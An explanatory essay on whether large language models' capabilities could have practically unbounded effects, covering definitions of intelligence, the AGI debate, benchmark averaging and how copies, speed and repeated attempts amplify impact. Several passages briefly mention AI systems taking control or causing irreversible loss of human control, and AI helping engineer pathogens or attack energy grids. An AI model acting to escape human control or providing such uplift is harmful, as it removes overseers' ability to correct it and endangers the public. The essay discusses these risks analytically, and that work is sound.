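# Does the intelligence of large language models imply practically unbounded potential for drastic consequences, good or bad?

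## What is the claim, and what do its words mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and use software tools. LLMs run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Researchers have argued about whether these systems are intelligent since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A second claim is that the potential effects of LLMs deserve attention before anybody settles what intelligence is. The argument is that LLMs can already do a great deal and can do more every year, so their effects on the world could come to exceed anything people have brought about before, for good or ill.

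Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words differently. "Intelligence", "imply" and "unbounded" each have a strong sense and a weak one, so someone who rejects the claim in its strong senses may not disagree with someone who means the weak ones.

### How developers build an LLM

A neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next layer. Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and whatever the network learns is stored in its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion weights. They get their values through a very long series of small corrections, rather than from a programmer setting them by hand.

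In the first stage, pre-training, the network is trained on text such as web pages, books and video transcripts. Melanie Mitchell (2026), in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates a single step with the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. "Deserved" should get a fairly high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the network's weights so that the word that actually followed would get a higher probability next time.

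Engineers measure a network's progress by its loss. For one word, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Pre-training lowers the average loss over an enormous body of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The formula has no term for grammar or geography, but a network that has picked up some geography predicts sentences about rivers better, so the corrections made during training favour it.

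The model this stage produces is awkward to use because it tends to continue an instruction, as if it were the opening of a document, instead of carrying it out. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes the usual remedies. Developers train the model on good answers that people wrote. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores.

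The score can come from people, who compare several answers and pick the best, or from a program that checks whether code passes its tests or a sum is right. Tasks are checkable if their answers are easy to test reliably for correctness. They matter throughout this report because a model can learn them without being shown how. A model that only imitated people would have little to make it better than them, but with automatic checking its ability is no longer tied to theirs. Training with automatic checks has also improved "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and do better on hard problems when they get more computing time.

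To make an agent, developers wrap the model in software that gives it a memory, a web browser and a way to run programs. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This continues with little human input until the task is finished or abandoned. It doesn't require a new kind of network. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 as a system for producing text, and it was soon browsing the web and running chemistry experiments once people had connected it to the right tools.

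### Intelligence, capability and human level

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing thought it hopeless to begin with definitions. He argued that if common usage determined what "machine" and "think" mean, a Gallup poll could decide whether machines think, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation.

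"Intelligence" can refer to what goes on inside a system, such as whether it understands the words it handles, or to what the system gets done. This claim needs a different replacement for the word, "capability", which means what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it understands. The definition includes the conditions because a model that gets a long multiplication wrong in a single reply may get it right when it can run a program. Mitchell doubts that LLMs understand language as people do, and points out that they lack bodies and motives of their own. But she grants that they can greatly assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains. The first step of the claim requires only that concession, which is about capability.

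"Human level" means performance equal to that of a competent adult, or of an expert, and the term is very vague unless one specifies which of the two and on which tasks. In people, skill at one thing is a fair guide to skill at similar things, so an employer can learn something from a candidate's result in a professional examination. LLMs lack this regularity. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, while leading systems still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture. Researchers call such a profile jagged. Because of it, two people can disagree about whether the same model has passed human level and both be right about the tasks they have in mind.

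### The argument in five premises

With capability in the place of intelligence, the claim becomes an argument that one can check a line at a time.

1. LLMs have broad capability, even if it is unlike human intelligence or falls below it.
2. This capability is rising quickly, and nobody knows of anything that would stop it at human level.
3. People, or LLMs working as agents, can turn capability into effects on the world.
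4. Those effects can be good or bad.
5. Some of them would be very large and hard to reverse.

Therefore very large effects are possible, and the possibility deserves attention now.

The second premise combines a claim that can be measured, "rising quickly", with a claim about current knowledge, "nobody knows of anything that would stop it", which a single discovery could overturn. The third extends the argument from computers to hospitals, courts, factories and armies, with all their delays. The fourth is nearly beyond dispute. For example, skill at finding flaws in software helps both engineers who fix them and thieves who exploit them. In the fifth, "hard to reverse" is a separate condition from "very large", because a society can correct a large mistake if it keeps the means to do so. Some of the feared harms would take those means away. Benefits can also last, since a cure remains known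 after it is discovered.

The conclusion also goes beyond the premises. The five premises describe what LLMs can do and cause, so they cannot establish what deserves attention without a further premise about the downsides of acting or not acting. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, state such a premise explicitly when they say that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, argues similarly about jobs that the case for starting to act does not depend on knowing which labour market forecast is correct. The safety report, however, warns that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work.

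### Guaranteed, likely or possible

"Implies" could mean that capability guarantees drastic effects. That is false, or at least false on any timetable that matters to people now living. Morris (2026) notes in *VET*, a framework for sorting public arguments about AI, that driverless cars have a better safety record than human drivers, yet public distrust, regulation and infrastructure have kept them to a few cities. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because machines would plainly do better within five years. Mitchell writes that ten years later AI has replaced no radiologists and hospitals are short of them. These cases don't prove that the effects will never come, but they show that a machine can be good at the central task of an occupation for years while people keep working in it.

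A weaker reading is that capability makes drastic effects likely. To defend this one needs probabilities for the separate steps, and because all the steps have to hold, the total is smaller than any of them. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also led the two works with colleagues named above, has published an estimate of this form for catastrophe, meaning harm on a global scale such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over the future. It combines four probabilities:

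P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

For the harm to follow, A must hold, at least one of B and C must hold, and D, which would avert it, must fail. If each of the four conditions has a probability of one half, the probability of harm is about 19 per cent. If A, B and C each have a probability of nine tenths and D has one tenth, it is about 80 per cent. These calculations assume that the conditions are independent, which they may not be. The formula is useful mainly because a person who says "likely" must then state which step they are confident about.

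The weakest reading is that capability leaves drastic effects possible. The argument in five premises concludes only this. Hardly anything is impossible, and nobody can attend to everything, so "possible" needs a stricter meaning. An effect should count as possible only if we can describe a route to it from capabilities that exist, or that present trends would produce, and no known obstacle makes that route negligible. This standard is modest, but evidence can show that a particular route fails it.

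### Practically unbounded

"Practically unbounded" means that the potential consequences have no known ceiling near the scale of past changes caused by humans, such as industrialisation, the world wars and the eradication of smallpox. The potential cannot be literally unbounded, because computation uses energy and chips, experiments take time, and only so much matter is within reach. The claim therefore allows that the effects of LLMs are finite, but it would be false if those effects had to stay smaller than those of, say, the personal computer.

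"Drastic" is a weaker word than "practically unbounded". Electricity changed nearly everything about daily life over several decades. Someone who expects LLMs to change life about as much expects drastic consequences, but within the range history has already shown. That person can accept most of the argument and still reject "practically unbounded".

The phrase describes the state of knowledge, so it shares the second premise's weakness, which is that a ceiling may exist even if nobody knows of it. Proposed ceilings on capability have not lasted well. In February 2026, the safety report listed mathematical problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not solve. By June, Morris could cite AI solutions to long-standing open problems, including the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry question open since 1946. This counts against confident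 claims about the limits of LLMs' capability. It does not show that their potential effects on the world are equally unlimited, because most things people care about, unlike a proof, cannot be completed just by having a computer check them.

### From Turing to the chatbots

The idea predates large language models. In a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) asked his listeners to assume that machines able to simulate the human mind were possible, and to consider what would follow. He said that such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. They would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage we should expect them to take control.

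The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so he argued that this machine could design better ones, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge reproduces the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), including its final condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good had hopes for the machine as well as fears. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the statement that human survival depends on building one early. He predicted, correctly, that it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century, which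 did not happen.

Both men reasoned from a machine that had already overtaken people or was about to, so the argument was easy to set aside while no such machine was in sight. The basis of the argument changed in 2023, because there were now real systems to argue about.

Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, made the case for the second premise. He observed that the first GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 hardly differ in design, yet the first GPT could not reliably write a coherent paragraph and GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of work. The difference was scale, as GPT-3 used roughly 20,000 times as much computation as the first GPT. Loss falls so regularly with scale that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from small models that had together used about a thousandth of its resources. But particular skills often appear abruptly, so a company that pays for a larger model is, in Bowman's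 phrase, buying a "mystery box". He also argued that human performance sets no upper limit, because LLMs train on far more text than any person could read and because reinforcement learning can reward a good answer that no human has demonstrated.

In a *Science* article first circulated in October 2023, Bengio and colleagues noted that AI had already passed people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold, and they saw no fundamental reason for progress to halt at human level elsewhere. Software can also run faster than a person thinks, and operators can copy it by the million. From this they drew both halves of the claim, that AI could bring cures for disease and higher living standards, and that it could lead to an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems. Games and protein folding show that human ability is not a general limit for machines, but they are weak evidence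 about LLMs in particular, since different systems did that work and success in both is easy to score.

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, drew a similar warning from psychology, without assuming that LLMs think as people do. She suggested that LLMs might be elaborate parrots, or might be developing into either a faster version of human intelligence or an intelligence so different that people would be slow to recognise it. She thought that only the first possibility clearly posed no threat to human existence. Her tests of GPT-3.5 and a few other models suggested that they were not becoming human-like. This did not reassure her, since it could also mean that an unfamiliar kind of intelligence was developing. The "even if" in the first premise allows for that case.

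The third premise is now the most disputed. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and the roboticist Rodney Brooks grant that the technology is useful, but expect institutions to take decades to absorb it, as they did with electricity and computers. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the first premise, and the psychologist Gary Marcus rejects the second for current model designs. Mathematical results from 2026 have made both positions harder to defend.

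## How intelligent are large language models, and does the answer decide their impact?

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that the machines Turing had imagined already exist. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), concluded that current LLMs have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for machine intelligence about as broad as a person's. Many of their critics agree that LLMs can do many things but deny that this amounts to human-level intelligence. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure it.

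### The case that human-level intelligence has arrived

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They reject requirements that no person could meet, such as being right about everything or good at every subject. They also don't require a machine to work like a brain or to be a superintelligence, which would be more intelligent than people.

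Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an account for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which is roughly what Turing's game tests. In a San Diego experiment from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, far more often than they recognised the real people. The expert tier covers olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning, and the superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think the best LLMs have passed the first two tiers, and that this is enough, because hardly any human reaches the third. AI has since settled long-open problems in mathematics, so the best systems are now in or near the superhuman tier, at least in that subject.

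They also answer ten objections, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a philosophy blog discussion, reproduces several of the answers. Critics object that LLMs have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, if it answered correctly but only when asked, would still count as intelligent. They answer the objection that LLMs lack bodies by pointing out that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Critics also object that children learn a concept from a few examples while LLMs need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

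The answer about bodies fits poorly with their own definition of general intelligence. As Daniel Story pointed out in the blog's comments, they define it by what humans can do, then treat it as a prejudice when critics mention human tasks that involve moving about. The chess answer is sound for chess but weaker for a new employee, whom a firm hires partly for what they will have learned after a few months.

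### Whether good answers are enough

Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour because people judge one another that way, without looking inside anyone's head. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply also published in *Nature*, objected that humans and LLMs are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands the mechanism behind human thought, and the concept of intelligence comes from humans. But engineers built LLMs and know the principle they run on, the statistical prediction of text. Vannacci holds that this principle already explains LLMs' behaviour, so there is no reason to add intelligence to the explanation, and that establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

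The trouble with this standard is that a machine would stop being intelligent as soon as somebody understood it, and so would people if neuroscientists ever finished their work. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) agrees that an LLM predicts the next word, but in the same sense that he is firing neurons while also writing an essay. Calling the mechanism known is also a stretch. Leon Bergen, the linguist among the four who wrote in *Nature*, admits that people have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

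The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the objection on Daily Nous. In principle, a gigantic look-up table with a stored reply for every possible conversation could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin uses it only to show that good answers don't prove intelligence. How the answers were produced is also evidence. A shopper who can normally recognise fruit at a glance has to look harder after learning that the shop might also stock convincing fakes.

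### Jagged performance

Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review is largely about examining models' abilities more closely. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to problems from a school mathematics test. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis, but a solver that treats the remark as an instruction subtracts five and gets 185. All the models the Apple team tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals, a weakness researchers call brittleness.

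Test questions can also leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, so it had probably seen the older problems already. A system can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. One neural network for classifying skin lesions relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions. Mitchell attributes such failures to weak generalisation, meaning that the models apply what they have learned to new cases less well than people do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said much the same in the autumn of 2025.

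Her examples are old for the field, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the lesion study from 2018. Contamination also cannot explain a proof of something that nobody had proved before. But a model that solves hard problems can still fail on easy ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes local, opaque failures, in which a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. In a field experiment with management consultants, AI improved the work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A high average therefore gives little assurance to users who cannot tell which sort of task they have.

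Mitchell also reports that some scholars regard LLMs as a cultural technology, like writing, the printing press, libraries and markets, all of which give people access to what others have worked out. On this view, asking how intelligent an LLM is makes no more sense than asking how intelligent a library is. The choice of metaphor has practical consequences. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, a defence that would make no sense for a library. Scholars who see LLMs as a cultural technology still expect them to transform society over time. The metaphor fits chatbots better than agents, which, unlike libraries, can write and run programs.

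### Ten domains and two averages

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to Chen and colleagues, describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", and therefore answers their question yes in one sense and no in another. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested such abilities separately in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on tests of human ability, and which underlies most modern IQ tests.

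The list has ten domains worth ten points each, and every domain divides into narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction two, and working out what other people believe two. Planning and adapting to an unstated rule are worth one each. GPT-5 dropped two points on induction and one on adapting, which left it with seven. The full results, in points out of ten, were these:

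| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (per cent) | 27 | 57 |

Neither model could store anything lasting from its conversations. A user who explained a project on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday.

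A full score describes somebody who has mastered all ten domains, and plenty of educated people would fall short of it, so a score of 57 per cent does not mean 57 per cent as intelligent as an ordinary graduate. People grade the tasks by hand, so two graders may differ. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the equal weights are a choice, and they warn against relying on the total. A system could score 90 per cent overall and zero for storing memories, a form of amnesia that the total would not show.

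Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, dealt with this problem by changing the way of averaging. Take a system with only four domains, which scores 0.9 on three of them and 0.01 on the last. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by four:

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.01) / 4 ≈ 0.68

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root:

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01)^(1/4) ≈ 0.29

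The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single very low score can pull it down even when the others are high. If the weak domain improves from 0.01 to 0.3, the arithmetic mean rises modestly, to 0.75, while the geometric mean more than doubles, to 0.68. If one of the strong domains improves from 0.9 to 1, neither mean changes much.

Both are cases of one formula, in which the exponent p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

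M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean. Setting p to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 gets 24 per cent and GPT-4 gets 7 per cent, using practically the same domain scores as before (Fourati's figures for GPT-5 average 58 rather than 57).

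A zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces it with one in a million. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 per cent with this floor but would be about 31 per cent with a floor of one in a thousand, although no memory test could distinguish between the two floors. Most of the fall from 57 to 24 therefore comes from one zero and how sharply the formula lowers the average because of it.

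Which average is better depends on how work uses the abilities. The arithmetic mean is suitable if each task uses only one ability, since a system with no memory could still do all the tasks that don't require it. If every task needs all ten abilities, the geometric mean is more suitable. Real work is somewhere in between, and varies by occupation.

### Scores for later models

Several generations of models have followed GPT-5, so both figures are out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rival framework from Google DeepMind with its own ten faculties, but the profiles it presents are of hypothetical systems. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-4 scores 126, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153 (November 2025)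 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 162 (June 2026). These scores are not percentages of human ability, so they can't be converted into AGI scores. They suggest steady improvement but don't show whether anyone has filled the gap in memory.

Adam Khoja, one of the researchers behind the ten-domain score, expects the gaps to close fairly soon. In a note to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he gives a 50 per cent chance that some model will score 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, written in early 2026, guessed that GPT-5.4 inside good agent software would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory. But he doubted it would reach the human level in every domain, and suspected that even a full score would leave out abilities that are hard to test.

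Todd's guess also raises the question of whether help from software should count. Agents often make up for poor memory by keeping notes or rereading a very long record of their work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a weakness. Very long records are expensive, and in their view the method fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, tools included, though they concede that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system is better for predicting effects, because that is what people will use. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people also differ widely in the tools they have, so the human side of the comparison isn't fixed either.

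### Whether the label decides the impact

A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, complained that LLMs draw on data, memory and energy that no person has. He compared crediting them with intelligence on that basis to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight. This is a fair objection to calling LLMs intelligent, but it has little bearing on their effects, which don't depend on whether we call them intelligent.

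The effects of an LLM depend on which tasks it can do, how reliably it does them and at what cost. Both sides in the dispute acknowledge that they leave these out. Chen and colleagues treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible products of intelligence, not as part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation. They also list kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that could engineer a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and one that could run a cyber campaign against an energy grid.

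An LLM's usefulness can depend on the cost of checking its work as well as on its intelligence. Suppose a person charges £100 for a task. An LLM attempts it for £2 and is right half the time, somebody checks the result for £10, and the person does the task if the result fails the check. The average cost is 2 + 10 + 0.5 × 100, or £62, so using the LLM saves more than a third of the money even though it fails half the time. If the check costs £60 instead, the average rises to £112, and using the same LLM wastes money. This calculation assumes that the check catches every error, which is often untrue outside programming and mathematics. Even a machine that matched an educated adult in all ten domains would change little if it cost more than hiring one.

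A low score is compatible with large effects, but the largest effects may depend on the abilities that score lowest. Todd argues that an AI narrower than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, as computers did. One that could do nearly everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, or even a new species, and he thinks it could bring explosive economic growth or leave people without control. If he is right, human-level ability is a meaningful threshold, and closing the last few gaps could matter more than all the progress before them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a system that beats people in 80 per cent of domains, which may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 per cent.

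Missing abilities do the most harm in long tasks. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at every step, it finishes a task of 100 steps about 37 per cent of the time and one of 500 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. If it noticed and repaired nine in ten of these mistakes, its chances would rise to about 90 per cent and 61 per cent. Psychologists call this monitoring of one's own work metacognition. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) lists metacognition and the ability to update one's knowledge among the things that current models are short of. It also says that these shortfalls hold back the step from chatbots to full agents, which it acknowledges is a presumption and not an experimental result. The presumption is plausible, since a mistake that an agent never notices can spoil everything it does afterwards.

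Different effects need different abilities, however. An agent can look for a flaw in a piece of software in one sitting and quickly test whether it has succeeded, so lasting memory hardly matters. The bottleneck argument is stronger for running a company or a long research programme, where memory matters more, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Fourati also calculated that if a successor to GPT-5 scored 30 per cent instead of zero for storing memories, with everything else unchanged, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would go from 16 per cent to roughly 55. If large effects do need all the abilities together, they could arrive abruptly when somebody fixes the last weak one, after years in which that weakness had kept them small.

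Rapaport sets the label aside for a different reason. He doesn't think LLMs are intelligent in the full sense, because he finds that they lack initiative, real beliefs and any concern for truth, among other things, though he allows that some of this list may already be out of date. But he reads Turing's test as being about how people will respond to a machine that seems intelligent, and the public already trusts LLMs. When Rapaport searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary merged two men with the same name and told him that Grier was an actor, a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy. Whether or not the system is really intelligent, a reader who believes this summary is equally misinformed and needs the same habit of checking.

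This works well for answers that somebody already has and can check. It works less well for predicting how a system will behave in situations that nobody has tried yet, so Maudlin's interest in where the answers come from is justified there. If an LLM answers well because it has formed something like a model of the world, its skill should carry over to unfamiliar problems. If it relies on having seen many similar questions, it should do worse as problems become less similar to those. Researchers can test which is happening in a given case without defining intelligence. They can change the problem, as the Apple team did with the kiwis, and see whether the model still answers correctly.

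## How can a system short of human level have very large effects?

An LLM's operators can copy it, run it faster than a person can think, and connect it to a large part of the world's population at once. They could do none of this with a human worker who had exactly the same abilities.

### Copies, speed and breadth of knowledge

It takes about 25 years to raise and educate a scientist, and each additional one takes just as long. Training an LLM is also slow and expensive, but after that a second copy needs only the chips to run it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team of 10,000 agents produced it using millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to a Scientific American report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).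 Bengio and colleagues say that AI systems can also exchange information at higher bandwidth than people, which ought to make such large teams easier to run.

Running many copies of a system multiplies its output only if the work can be divided among them. Ten thousand proofreaders can get through a library in days by splitting up the books, but the same number of average chess players voting on every move would probably still lose to a grandmaster.

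Speed has a similar effect to copying, and it also helps with work whose steps have to be done in order. Suppose an agent works ten times as fast as a person and never stops. In a week of 168 hours, it does what a person would do in 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks of 40 hours. The advantage disappears whenever the agent has to wait for something slower, such as a cell culture to grow or a planning committee to decide.

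Breadth of knowledge is harder to quantify. A human expert knows one or two specialities well, while an LLM's training text covers nearly all of them. A hundred specialities make 4,950 pairs, and for many of those pairs there may be hardly anybody who knows both fields. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an AI proof about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced. According to the proof itself, its main contribution was to make two existing methods compatible. A theorem has the same consequences whether its proof contains a new idea or combines two old ones, though some mathematicians will think less of a result of the second kind.

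### Narrow strengths and wide use

A system that is weak on average can still be better than anyone at one thing. In 2025 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that even a small advantage over people can be enough for major scientific progress (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*). This is plausible because a discovery needs only one person or machine able to make it, and people can supply whatever the machine lacks. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic spent $100,000 having Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography, and Claude found some. Cryptography is a narrow field, but the same few methods protect banks, phones and governments, so a flaw in one method could affect an enormous number of people.

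More than a billion people now use AI, so small effects on each person can add up to large ones. If an LLM saves each of a billion people five minutes a day, the daily total is about 83 million hours, or ten million eight-hour working days. Harm adds up in the same way. If each of them asks one question a day and one answer in a million gets somebody into serious trouble, that is a thousand people a day. Human advisers make mistakes too, but their mistakes vary from one adviser to another, while a popular model can give the same bad advice to everybody who asks, and an update can change that advice everywhere overnight.

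LLMs can also have large effects by making many people slightly more able. If skill at some activity follows a bell curve, about 32,000 people in a billion could do a project that demands skill four standard deviations above the average. If an LLM raises everybody's skill by half a standard deviation, about 233,000 could, roughly seven times as many. For a project that demands only one standard deviation above the average, the same help slightly less than doubles the number, from 159 million to 309 million. Modest help therefore makes the largest proportional difference for the rarest abilities, which include designing a vaccine and designing a weapon. The calculation assumes that everybody gains equally and that skill is the only obstacle. Uplift experiments, which measure how much more people achieve with an AI system than with their other resources, test whether anything like this happens.

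### Repeated attempts

Copies and speed both allow an LLM to try again, and trying again can make up for a surprising amount of weakness. Let p be the probability that one try succeeds. The probability that n independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent and n is 300, the chance of at least one right answer is about 95 per cent. If each try costs £1 and somebody can recognise the right answer at once, a 95 per cent chance of solving the problem costs £300. A better model that succeeds one time in ten needs only 29 tries for the same chance, but at £20 a try it would cost £580, nearly twice as much.

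Longer reasoning has some of the same effect within a single try, since a model with hours to think can drop an approach that fails and start on another. Brown said that OpenAI's o1 model thought for seconds, and that the experimental model behind the company's 2025 olympiad result thought for hours.

All this depends on the check. Suppose the check accepts every right answer but also accepts 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 tries at p = 1 per cent, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The check accepts the 100 and another 495, so only 17 per cent of the accepted answers are right. In general, if the check accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

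p / [p + (1 − p) × f]

This formula doesn't include the number of tries, so more computing doesn't help. A user who takes the first accepted answer will need about 17 tries on average and will be wrong five times out of six. For 95 per cent of accepted answers to be right, the check could let through only about one in 1,900 wrong answers. A solver that is right half the time reaches 95 per cent with the original check, which lets through 5 per cent of wrong answers. So a weaker system needs a stricter checker, which is a problem if the checker is another LLM.

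### Long chains of steps

An agent with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step finishes a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time, but it can try again. If somebody can check only the finished product, the agent needs seven attempts at the whole task, or 700 steps, for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. With a 1,000-step task, each attempt has only about a one in 23,000 chance of success, so repeating the whole task becomes impractical.

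If there is a reliable check after every step, however, the agent repeats only the step that failed, and finishes the 1,000-step task in about 1,010 steps on average. The number of steps between checks therefore limits the agent more than the length of the task does.

Mathematics has such checks. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers generally do this checking, and Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing proofs that a computer can check. *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, reports that an internal Anthropic model has put a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The code ran to 13 million lines, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean*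 (Xena, 2026). A proof that long could not come out right if one mistake in every hundred lines went uncorrected.

### Shared blind spots

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not. The copies have the same weights, so they all lack whatever training left out. They differ mainly in their prompts and in the random choice of each word.

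Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance per try on one problem in ten and no chance on the other nine. Its average success rate is 1 per cent. With 300 tries at every problem, it will solve only about 10 per cent of them, and another 3,000 tries would add nothing. If it had a 1 per cent chance on every problem, 300 tries at each would solve about 95 per cent. In general, for a given average rate, the more the chances vary between problems, the fewer problems repeated tries will solve. Different models, tools or human hints can help with problems that more copies of the same model can't solve.

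Copies of a model are also weak checkers of each other's work, because they share blind spots and each is likely to miss the kinds of mistakes it would make itself. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research problems of the First Proof challenge, and part of the process was having the model and ChatGPT exchange messages to verify the arguments. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

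The objection is strong when someone needs one particular problem solved, but much weaker when they will take whatever the model can solve. The expected number of successes over many problems is the sum of the chances of solving each one, even if the failures are closely related. A patient with a rare disease needs a cure for that disease, but a company looking for publishable theorems, or a thief looking for any bank with a weak password, can try thousands of targets and ignore the ones the model can't solve.

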